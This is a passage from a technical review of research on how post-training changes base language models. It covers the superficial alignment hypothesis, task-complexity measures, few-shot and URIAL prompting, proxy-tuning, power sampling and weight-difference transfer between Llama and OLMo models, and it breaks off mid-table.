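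Another experiment used questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended. The base model answered 8 of the direct questions correctly, and a copy tuned to answer multi-step questions answered 32. The tuning data contained no news of these events, so the improvement must have come from better use of what the model already knew or from better guessing. When given the new facts, the tuned copy also learned and used them more effectively than the base model did. Models can therefore learn facts after pretraining, but a result on 100 news events does little to refute the claim that "almost all" of their knowledge comes from pretraining.

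Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, looked at which part of the network has to change. They froze every internal layer of Llama-2 and trained only the output layer, the last matrix, which turns the network's internal activity into a score for each possible next token. The training target was the output of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own tuned version. Chen and colleagues define whatever the output layer can learn in this way as superficial, because it changes the choice of words but not how the network relates them to one another. Accuracy on GSM8K was as follows:

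| Version of Llama-2 | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Base model with the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| Base model tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Base model with retrained output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 23.0% | 32.4% |

On average, the new output layer recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. It recovered the whole gain on the safety and toxicity tests. Training on LIMA's examples, only 13 of which involved harmful requests, made the models less safe than the base models. In one mathematics problem, the model with the new output layer set out every step correctly but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to reasoning and the use of context.

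However, the output layer of the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 has about 131 million weights, ten million times as many as Morris and colleagues trained. The experiment shows that changing the output layer alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that the necessary changes are large.

### Lambert's elicitation theory

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, but his elicitation theory holds that post-training mostly extracts abilities the base model already has. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, compares the base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the first race. The best teams gain more from aerodynamics and other adjustments during the season than from one year's chassis to the next. Lambert's example is OLMoE Instruct, a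 small Ai2 model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, with most of the pretraining unchanged.

Lambert objects to the word "superficial". He thinks Zhou and colleagues were right that a few examples can change a model a great deal, but they tested this on chat, where style matters a lot. After RL on mathematics problems, a base model can write long chains of reasoning and do better on a range of reasoning tests. This changes what the model can do, though one could also describe it as a change of format. Lambert also sees RL as the best evidence for elicitation, because a few thousand RL prompts can produce better mathematics scores than supervised tuning on as many as 14.3 million examples.

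The theory is hard to test in this form. Lambert counts midtraining as elicitation, yet midtraining on mathematics and code may well teach a model something new. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new and often safer to assume that the model encountered it in pretraining. Under that assumption, almost any improvement counts as elicitation.

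Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line more precisely. In their terms, training elicits an ability if it raises the probability of responses that the model could already produce within a realistic number of attempts. It creates one if it brings new responses within reach. A better score does not show which of the two happened. When RL includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model $p_0$, the ideal result is

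$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that was right once in 1,000 attempts becomes right 96% of the time, although it produces nothing that it could not have produced before. If it was right once in a billion attempts, it is still right only 0.002% of the time. This is why researchers sample many answers from a base model before they call an ability new.

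### Task complexity

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the dispute to undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They instead ask how many bits someone must add to a pretrained model for it to reach a given score.

A task $T$ consists of inputs $x$, a distribution $p$ that determines how often each one comes up, and a function $S$ that scores an output. For school mathematics, $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program $P$ is its average over the inputs:

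$$\mathrm{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\bigl[S(x, P(x))\bigr]$$

The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

A self-contained program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to cope with ordinary English as well as arithmetic. Now let the program use a model's weights $\theta$ without counting them towards its length:

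$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to a task if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \leq b$, meaning that a program of at most $b$ bits can reach the score $\delta$ when it has access to the model. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, for many useful tasks, the shortest program is long without the pretrained model and short with it. They plot the best score they can reach at each program length rather than setting a threshold for "short" or for a good score.

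### How they find short programs

No general procedure can find the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper bound. If a 5,000-bit program scores 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs and kept the best at each length. They counted the script and any data it loads, but not Python or its libraries.

The programs use techniques that earlier researchers had offered as evidence for the hypothesis. Some contain a prompt that they place before each question. Others contain training examples and tune the model on them before answering. The rest contain already trained LoRA parameters, usually at 16 bits each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples, so text that the model predicts well takes up few bits.

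This way of counting also limits how much information supervised tuning can add. Anyone with the base model, the training examples, the script and a short random seed can reproduce the tuned weights. Tuning therefore adds no more information than the compressed examples, script and seed contain, even if it changes every weight. If LIMA's examples compress to two bits per token, they take up about 190 kilobytes, and that is roughly the most that tuning on them could add to a model with 65 billion weights. Other researchers had measured the change by compressing the difference between tuned and base weights to about one bit per weight. At that rate, the difference for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, takes up 3 billion bits, while the largest training set in these experiments compresses to about 30 million bits.

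### The measurements

Without adaptation, the pretrained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Among the shortest programs, those that used prompts did best. The script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits, so if the 4,358-bit program used one, the compressed prompt took up only about 80 bytes. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

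Further gains required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as long as the one that scored 6.2 points lower. Even longer programs hardly improved the score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared different stages of training. For Olmo3-7B they found:

| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Precise instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
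| Best score with random weights | 1.1% | 26.6% |
| Best score after pretraining | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Program length for that score | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) |
| Length beyond which scores barely rise after post-training | about 10,000 bits | about 10,000 bits |

Without pretraining, the same tuning data and methods were nearly useless for mathematics, which is strong evidence that pretraining supplies most of what the task requires. After post-training, a program of little more than a kilobyte was enough for strong scores. The weights now effectively contained the information that the longer programs had supplied.

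The size of this last effect is uncertain. The post-training data of both model families included training examples for GSM8K and IFEval, so the models had practised these tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and ran further tests on translation and textual entailment to separate out the effect of practice, but the figures above still include it. Their "pretrained" models also come from the end of the first training stage, before midtraining. SmolLM3's midtraining stages used 3.2 trillion tokens, compared with 8 trillion in the first stage, so some of the change they attribute to post-training may have happened during midtraining.

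Upper bounds can also be far too high. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, the size of a complete new copy of its weights. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues had trained that copy on the dataset that compresses to about 30 million bits. By their reasoning, a program that stored the dataset and repeated the training should score about as well at less than a thousandth of the length. So the claim that a pretrained model can need gigabytes to reach its best score seems to result from the methods they tried. No comparable bound exists for the complexity of a task without any model, so they could not measure $I(T_\delta; \theta)$ either.

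Program length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program. The 26 bytes that Morris and colleagues trained are a very short description of a change, but finding them took up to 90,000 attempts at mathematics problems.

### What the definition resolves

With this definition, Vergara-Browne and colleagues have a good reply to Chen and colleagues. Retraining only the output layer produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives, so its failure in mathematics does not show that adaptation needs a lot of information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict "superficial" to what a single linear layer can do. Chen and colleagues' finding about where in the network the change has to occur still holds, since it does not depend on program length.

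Their reply to Raghavendra and colleagues mostly restates the finding that more examples keep improving accuracy, as a curve on which higher scores need longer programs. This removes the apparent contradiction, because a short program can do a task fairly well even if doing it very well takes a long one. But without a threshold for "short", the curve cannot show whether the hypothesis is true, and anyone who wants the last few points of accuracy still has to collect the data.

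Lambert objects that the changes are too important to be called superficial. That objection is weaker if "superficial" refers only to the number of bits, because a few hundred bytes can clearly have a large effect. His harder problem, how to tell a new skill from an old one, remains, because even a short program could contain a simple rule that is new to the model.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) addresses that problem directly. It lists accuracy, loss, number of examples and description length among the measures that do not cleanly separate elicitation from teaching, and proposes a different one. Encode each training example $x_i$ with the model as it was just before training on it, add up the bits, and subtract what the finished model would need for the same $n$ examples:

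$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(x_i) \; - \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_n(x_i)$$

The result estimates how much predictive information the weights absorbed. In an invented case with 50 examples, the finished model needs 20 bits to encode each one. If the first example takes 100 bits during training and each later one takes 20, the excess is 80 bits, all from the first example. If the number falls steadily from 100 to 20 over the 50 examples, the excess is 2,000 bits. We would expect the first pattern when training only has to indicate which existing ability to use. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can unlock a large part of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability.

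## Using a base model without changing its weights

Developers can also adapt a base model without training it, either by writing a prompt that makes the desired answer a likely continuation or by changing how software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Prompts did best among the shortest programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues built. If a model with frozen weights can be made to behave like a tuned one, its ability to do so did not come from tuning.

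### Few-shot prompting

A few-shot prompt can be as short as this one:

```
Albert Einstein was German
Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
Marie Curie was
```

The prompt does not name the task. GPT-3 still gave "Polish" the highest probability as the next word, even though "a" or "born" would be more usual after "Marie Curie was". The examples change only the text that the model continues, so the next user has to supply them again.

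To test GPT-3 this way, Brown and colleagues drew examples at random from a task's training set and put them before each test question. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, usually adjusting for length. Some of the results from 2020 were:

| Test | No examples | One example | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
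| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| High-school reading exams (RACE) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | – |
| Reversing the letters of a word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |

Examples helped a great deal when they made clear what form the answer should take. In LAMBADA, the answer is always the last word of a sentence, but the passage alone doesn't indicate to a base model that the sentence must end there. Several fill-in-the-blank examples made clear that the answer should be exactly one word, though the model did worse with a single example than with none.

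GPT-3 was weak at comparing two sentences. It scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, when asked whether a word had the same meaning in both, and Brown and colleagues found no phrasing that helped. It did better at arithmetic, scoring 80.2% on three-digit addition. Memorisation can't explain much of that score, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 problems.

Base models have improved greatly since then, and researchers now prompt them differently. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raise its model's scores on competition mathematics. On harder problems, however, the examples can limit how long the model reasons, so the developers leave them out and sample many answers.

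### Why the examples help

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out how a model could recognise a task from pretraining instead of learning it from the prompt. A document usually keeps to one subject and form, which they call its concept. Biographies, for instance, often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Pretraining rewards a model for inferring the concept early, as it does for inferring the kind of writer, and a few-shot prompt triggers the same inference. For a set of possible concepts $\theta$, the prediction for an answer $y$ is

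$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose only two concepts are possible: names followed by occupations, with a starting probability of 90%, and names followed by nationalities, with 10%. If each example is five times as likely under the nationality concept, two examples raise that concept's probability to 74% and three raise it to 93%.

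Prompts contain transitions that are rare in ordinary text, though, such as "German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, for a simplified kind of artificial text, the inference still succeeds if each example carries more information about the concept than the odd transitions obscure. They also pretrained small networks on such text, and these learned from examples in the prompt and did better with more and longer examples. Removing the structure of shared concepts from the pretraining text showed that the ability depended on it, as the theory predicts. Larger networks did better even at the same pretraining loss, which the theory does not explain.

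The proof assumes that the task was among the concepts in pretraining, so it can't show whether a model also learns new tasks from a prompt. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which Transformers behaved like Bayesian predictors even on kinds of function absent from their pretraining. *AutoElicit* (2024), however, cites evidence that large language models are not Bayesian in this sense. When the order of examples carries no information, a Bayesian predictor that generates further examples itself should not, on average, drift away from its first forecast, but language models do. "Recognising the task" is a good description of much few-shot prompting, but probably not an exact account of how the model calculates its predictions.

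A second line of research looks for the parts of the network responsible for in-context learning. Attention heads are components of a Transformer that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern. For example, in the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the first head records at each position which token came before, so the position of "sat" carries a record of "cat". At the final "cat", the second head, called an induction head, attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

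Literal copying would answer the question about Marie Curie wrongly, with "German" or "Indian". Olsson and colleagues hypothesise that similar circuits match tokens that are alike rather than identical, and that these circuits account for most learning from the prompt. They measured this learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Early in training, the measure improved abruptly just as induction heads formed, and when a change to the network's design shifted one, it shifted the other too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of this learning, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

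*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a direct test on somewhat larger models. With their induction heads disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights still beat chance, but did much worse than it had with those heads working. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. These findings are compatible with the Bayesian account, since copying circuits could be part of how a network infers the task.

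### URIAL

Few-shot prompts can also demonstrate a manner of answering. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first measured how much a tuned model's manner of answering differs from its base model's. They had the tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and noted how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token.

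The base model's first choice was the same token 77.7% of the time, and the token was among its top three 92.2% of the time. Across three pairs of models with about 7 billion weights, roughly 5% to 8% of tokens fell outside the top three. These were mostly words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "cannot". The base model would also have chosen most of the words that carried the facts of an answer. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank quickly.

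This is good evidence that the tuned models took most of their facts from pretraining, but weaker evidence that tuning changed little. In an answer of 200 tokens, the base model would still choose a different token about 45 times, and an early "cannot" can determine whether the user gets an answer. Hewitt and colleagues compare this with chess, where a weak program might make the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated. The base model was also given the tuned model's text to continue, and might have written something very different without it.

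Lin and colleagues then tried to get the assistant's manner from a fixed prompt, URIAL. It has general instructions and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in all. One answer lists sources of renewable energy. Another responds to a question about torturing a friend who stole money by comforting the user and suggesting something better. The answers typically open in a friendly way, set out numbered points and end with a summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the models' answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The averages were:

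| Base model | Without examples | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples mattered a great deal, and Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 when they were plainly written. But style also counted directly in the ratings, since one of the six qualities rated was how engaging an answer was. Lin and colleagues say that mathematics, programming and work as an agent may still need tuning.

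In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested URIAL on more models, using a benchmark of two-part conversations scored out of 10. On the first answer, URIAL beat the official tuned version only for Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.95 with URIAL and 8.27 when tuned. For GPT-4, whose base model OpenAI let Zhao's team use, the scores were 7.96 and 8.96.

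Part of the effect came from the settings for choosing tokens. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalized repetition. With those settings and no examples, a later Mistral-7B scored 6.61, against 7.00 with URIAL. Tuned models gave good answers at almost any setting, so one benefit of tuning is that it makes poor continuations too improbable to be picked by accident.

First-answer scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples in the prompt. To make the comparison with tuning fair, Zhao and colleagues also tuned the base models on the same examples they put into prompts. For Mistral-7B, the two methods did equally well on first answers with up to about 50 examples, and tuning did better with more. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match prompting's best score. A developer with twenty good examples might therefore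 do as well by putting them into the prompt as by tuning on them.

They also altered the examples. With six examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81, but it scored only 2.13 when each question had its neighbour's answer. This differs from classification tasks, where earlier researchers had found that wrong labels in the prompt hardly matter. With the questions deleted, the model still scored 6.98, compared with 6.25 without any examples, so examples of good answers evidently helped even without the questions.

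### Light training and hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues tuned a base model on responses without instructions. They adjusted all of its weights on 1,030 responses, going through them at least five times, and used a separate set of requests to choose the number of passes. Their result therefore comes from a model whose weights had changed, although researchers sometimes cite it as showing that base models already follow instructions.

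Their training on one narrow task was similarly light, with 374 to 1,000 examples. Against an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B, the resulting models did as follows:

| Training data | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Python code | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |

The model trained on poems replied in prose when asked how the US states got their names. The model trained on mathematics also answered most requests normally, but it tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. A company that tunes a model for one job should therefore expect it to answer other requests too, and test it as a general chatbot.

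Hewitt and colleagues got Llama-2-7B to follow instructions to some extent without further training, by writing three rules that adjust its scores for the next token. The first makes stopping more likely as the answer grows longer. The second penalises tokens that the answer already contains. The third raises or lowers the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for instance making "I" and "should" less likely. With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after training on mathematics. But people had adjusted the rules by trial and error, and many of the answers were coherent but not good.

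### A small tuned model as a guide

Instead of writing rules by hand, a developer can take the adjustments from a small model. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, run three models side by side: the large base model, a small tuned model and the small model's own base version. For each possible next token, the software adds the difference between the two small models' scores to the large model's score:

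$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{small, tuned}} - s_{\text{small, base}}\bigr)$$

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and only three tokens are possible. With invented scores, the calculation is:

| | Paris | Lyon | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Small tuned model | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Small base model | 1 | 1 | 2 |
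| Combined score | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability, large base model alone | 26% | 4% | 71% |
| Probability, small tuned model alone | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Probability, combined | 91% | 5% | 5% |

The large model alone would probably write another question. The small tuned model answers, but is less reliable on geography. In the combination, the tendency to answer comes from the small pair and the knowledge comes from the large model. Adding a difference between weights follows the same idea but requires models of the same shape, while Liu and colleagues' method, proxy-tuning, requires only a shared vocabulary and access to the scores.

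They used Llama-2-7B and its chat version to guide Llama-2-70B:

| Test | 7B chat model | 70B base | 70B guided | 70B chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests (win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
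| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Guidance closed, by their calculation, an average of 88% of the gap between the base and chat models, but the results varied widely between tests. On the written TruthfulQA answers, the guided model beat the chat model, closing more than 100% of the gap. In mathematics, guidance closed only about half of it. Guidance was also of little use for programming. A 7-billion-weight model specialised in Python solved 68.9% of one set of problems within ten attempts, while Llama-2-13B guided by that model solved 65.7%. Small models can apparently pass on a manner of answering more easily than skill in mathematics or programming.

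### Sampling better reasoning

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use only the base model itself. They start from the suspicion that reinforcement learning (RL) mostly makes a model favour answers it already considered likely. If so, software should be able to do the same without training. They therefore sample whole answers $x$ from what they call the power distribution,

$$p_\alpha(x) \propto p(x)^\alpha$$

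with $\alpha = 4$. If one answer is twice as probable as another under the base model, it becomes 16 times as probable.

Developers commonly sharpen a model's choices by lowering the temperature, which raises the probability of each next token to a power and rescales. This differs from sampling from the power distribution, which applies the power to the probability of each complete answer. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which leads to one continuation with a total probability of 40%, or with B, which leads to three continuations with a total probability of 20% each. With a power of 4, low-temperature sampling weights A and B by $0.4^4$ and $0.6^4$, so it picks A 16% of the time. The power distribution weights them by $0.4^4$ and $3 \times 0.2^4$, so it picks A 84% of the time. The power distribution therefore favours a first step that leads to one likely answer over a step that leads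 to several less likely ones. This is useful in mathematics, where a plausible early step may not lead to a solution.

Calculating the power distribution exactly is infeasible because it would mean adding up every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method. The software generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and regenerates everything from there. It then keeps either the new version or the old one, with a chance that depends on their probabilities under the model, and never checks whether the answer is right. It repeats this process before moving on to the next block, ten times in the main calculation of the computing required.

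For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the accuracy of a single final answer was:

| Method | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to RL in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the RL model wasn't trained on. But low temperature alone produced more than three-quarters of the gain in mathematics, without extra compute. Karan and Du's most dramatic result, 73.2% for power sampling against 13.4% for RL in programming, is less impressive because it comes from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which is not a base model and which RL had made worse. Their comparison shows that a small RL run on mathematics gains little that sampling can't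 match, but not that this holds for the much longer RL runs behind current reasoning models.

Power sampling takes more computation than ordinary sampling. For an answer of $T$ tokens, with $N$ rewrites per block of $B$ tokens, it generates about $NT/4B$ times as many tokens. For the average answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many. The factor grows with the length of the answer, so at the same settings an answer ten times as long would need 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later variants, such as *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), use the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling.

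### The costs of leaving the weights alone

Tuning is done once, but these methods require extra computation for every answer. URIAL puts its 1,011 tokens before each request. Software can process these tokens once and store the result, as Lin and colleagues point out, but they still take up room in the context window. Proxy-tuning runs two extra models for every token. If each has 7 billion weights, they add a fifth to the number of weights in use when the main model has 70 billion, and more than double it when the main model has 13 billion.

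Conversations are a bigger problem for prompting. Lin and colleagues showed an example in which URIAL handled a follow-up question, but Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model with URIAL scored 5.04 on the second answer of a conversation, compared with 9.03 for the tuned GPT-4. Adding more examples of single exchanges to the prompt lowered the scores of second answers, eventually below those of the base model with no examples, while tuning on the same exchanges raised them.

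Longer example conversations partly solve this problem. When Zhao and colleagues extended each URIAL example to two exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B's score on second answers rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below its tuned version's 7.73.

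## Moving a finished adaptation to another model

Proxy-tuning adds the effect of tuning to a large model's scores. When two models have the same shape, a developer can add the effect to the weights instead. The arithmetic is done only once, and the resulting model runs as fast as any other of its size.

### The weight difference vector

Suppose that a certain weight is 0.50 in an old base model and 0.53 in its tuned version, so tuning raised it by 0.03. In a new base model, the weight in the same position is 0.48. Adding the old change gives 0.48 + 0.03 = 0.51. Software repeats this for every weight in the network and needs no training data. The full list of changes is the weight difference vector $\tau$, and a factor $\lambda$, which is 1 in this example, sets how strongly to apply it:

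$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They called $\tau$ a task vector and mostly applied it to the model it came from. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. This cut the original model's share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the vector's direction mattered. Adding the vectors for two image-recognition tasks to one model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models.

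This may not work, since the effect of one weight depends on many others. Tuning changes each weight very little, which probably helps. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared the 291 blocks of numbers that make up Llama 3.1 8B with those of its tuned version. Tuning had altered every block, but the changes were on average only about 4.5% as large as the weights.

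### The chat vector

In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the arithmetic to a version of Llama 2 13B that they had pretrained further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They added the chat vector, which is the difference in weights between Llama-2-Chat and the original Llama 2. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers to 80 questions at an average of 7.03 out of 10. The same Chinese model scored 6.13 with ordinary tuning on about 80,000 Chinese examples instead, and 7.37 with both the tuning and the chat vector. A Korean model scored 6.08 with the chat vector and 4.15 with ordinary tuning.

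The order of the steps mattered. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat on Chinese text and instructions, the resulting model scored 6.46, apparently because the later training reduced some of its chat ability. Adding the chat vector at the end avoids this loss. It also preserved the model's English ability. On the English version of the questions, a smaller model tuned on Chinese instructions scored 1.64, while one with the chat vector scored 7.04.

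Adding the vector can also make a model answer in English when it should use another language. After the addition, another Chinese model answered only 65% of the Chinese questions in Chinese. With half the vector, it always answered in Chinese, but its score fell from 7.07 to 4.61. Tuning on Chinese instructions first and then adding half the vector solved both problems, with a score of 7.89, but this means the developer has to collect instruction data after all.

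### Between Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1

*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* tests the case that matters most to developers, in which a company releases a new base model and everyone who tuned the old one has to start again. The researchers exchanged the differences of two Meta models with 8 billion weights:

| Model | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science questions (GPQA) |
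|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 34.5 | 17.3 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.0, Meta's tuned version | 76.6 | 28.8 | 81.1 | 64.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1's difference | 76.6 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 70.0 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 19.3 | 56.6 | 66.8 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.1, Meta's tuned version | 80.5 | 50.3 | 86.5 | 72.9 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0's difference | 83.3 | 29.9 | 79.8 | 65.1 | 32.6 |

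With the difference from Llama 3.0 added, Llama 3.1 followed precise instructions better than Meta's own tuned version, but it scored only 29.9 in competition mathematics, against 50.3 for Meta's version. Llama 3.0 with the difference from Llama 3.1 scored 44.7 in mathematics, far above the 28.8 of its own tuned version.

On MATH, then, the score depends mainly on which difference is added and hardly on the base model. The difference seems to carry skill as well as answer format, because two differences that carried only format should have helped about equally, especially since the prompts already showed the format in four worked examples. General knowledge scores follow the same pattern. Scores on the science questions don't, since the old difference helped more there, and on IFEval the better base model scored higher.

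This result doesn't settle whether tuning taught the skill. The two base models score within two points of each other on every test in the table, and Meta's later tuning may simply have made better use of abilities both already had. Their similarity also makes this an easy test. It shows that a difference still works after the move, but not that it combines well with a much better base model.

The weight difference after each stage of post-training can be transferred to another model. The researchers took three such differences from Tülu 3, which Ai2 had built on Llama 3.1 8B, and added each to Llama 3.0. The resulting models scored 26.3 on MATH with the difference from supervised fine-tuning, 38.1 with the one that also included preference training, and 37.6 with the one that also included reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 itself scored 31.6, 42.4 and 43.4 at those stages, four to six points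 higher each time. On IFEval, the transferred versions were at most three points behind, and they were slightly ahead for the last two stages. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) independently proposes the same arithmetic and also reports performance comparable to ordinary post-training.

For small languages, avoiding another round of tuning could matter more than a few points of accuracy. The researchers tuned Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.0 on about 15,000 examples each in Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added the resulting weight changes to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 3.1's Turkish score rose from 27.7, barely above guessing, to 43.2, the same as the tuned Llama 3.0. Malagasy rose from 27.6 to 32.3. Sinhala fell from 33.0 to 32.3, because Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the tuned Llama 3.0.

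### Five checkpoints of one model

To find out when the method fails, the researchers used five saved versions of a single model, OLMo 2 7B. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from pretraining, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps, the last being its end. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from the middle and end of midtraining, only 6,000 and 12,000 steps later. They tuned each one on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added the five differences to the other checkpoints. The GSM8K scores were:

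| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
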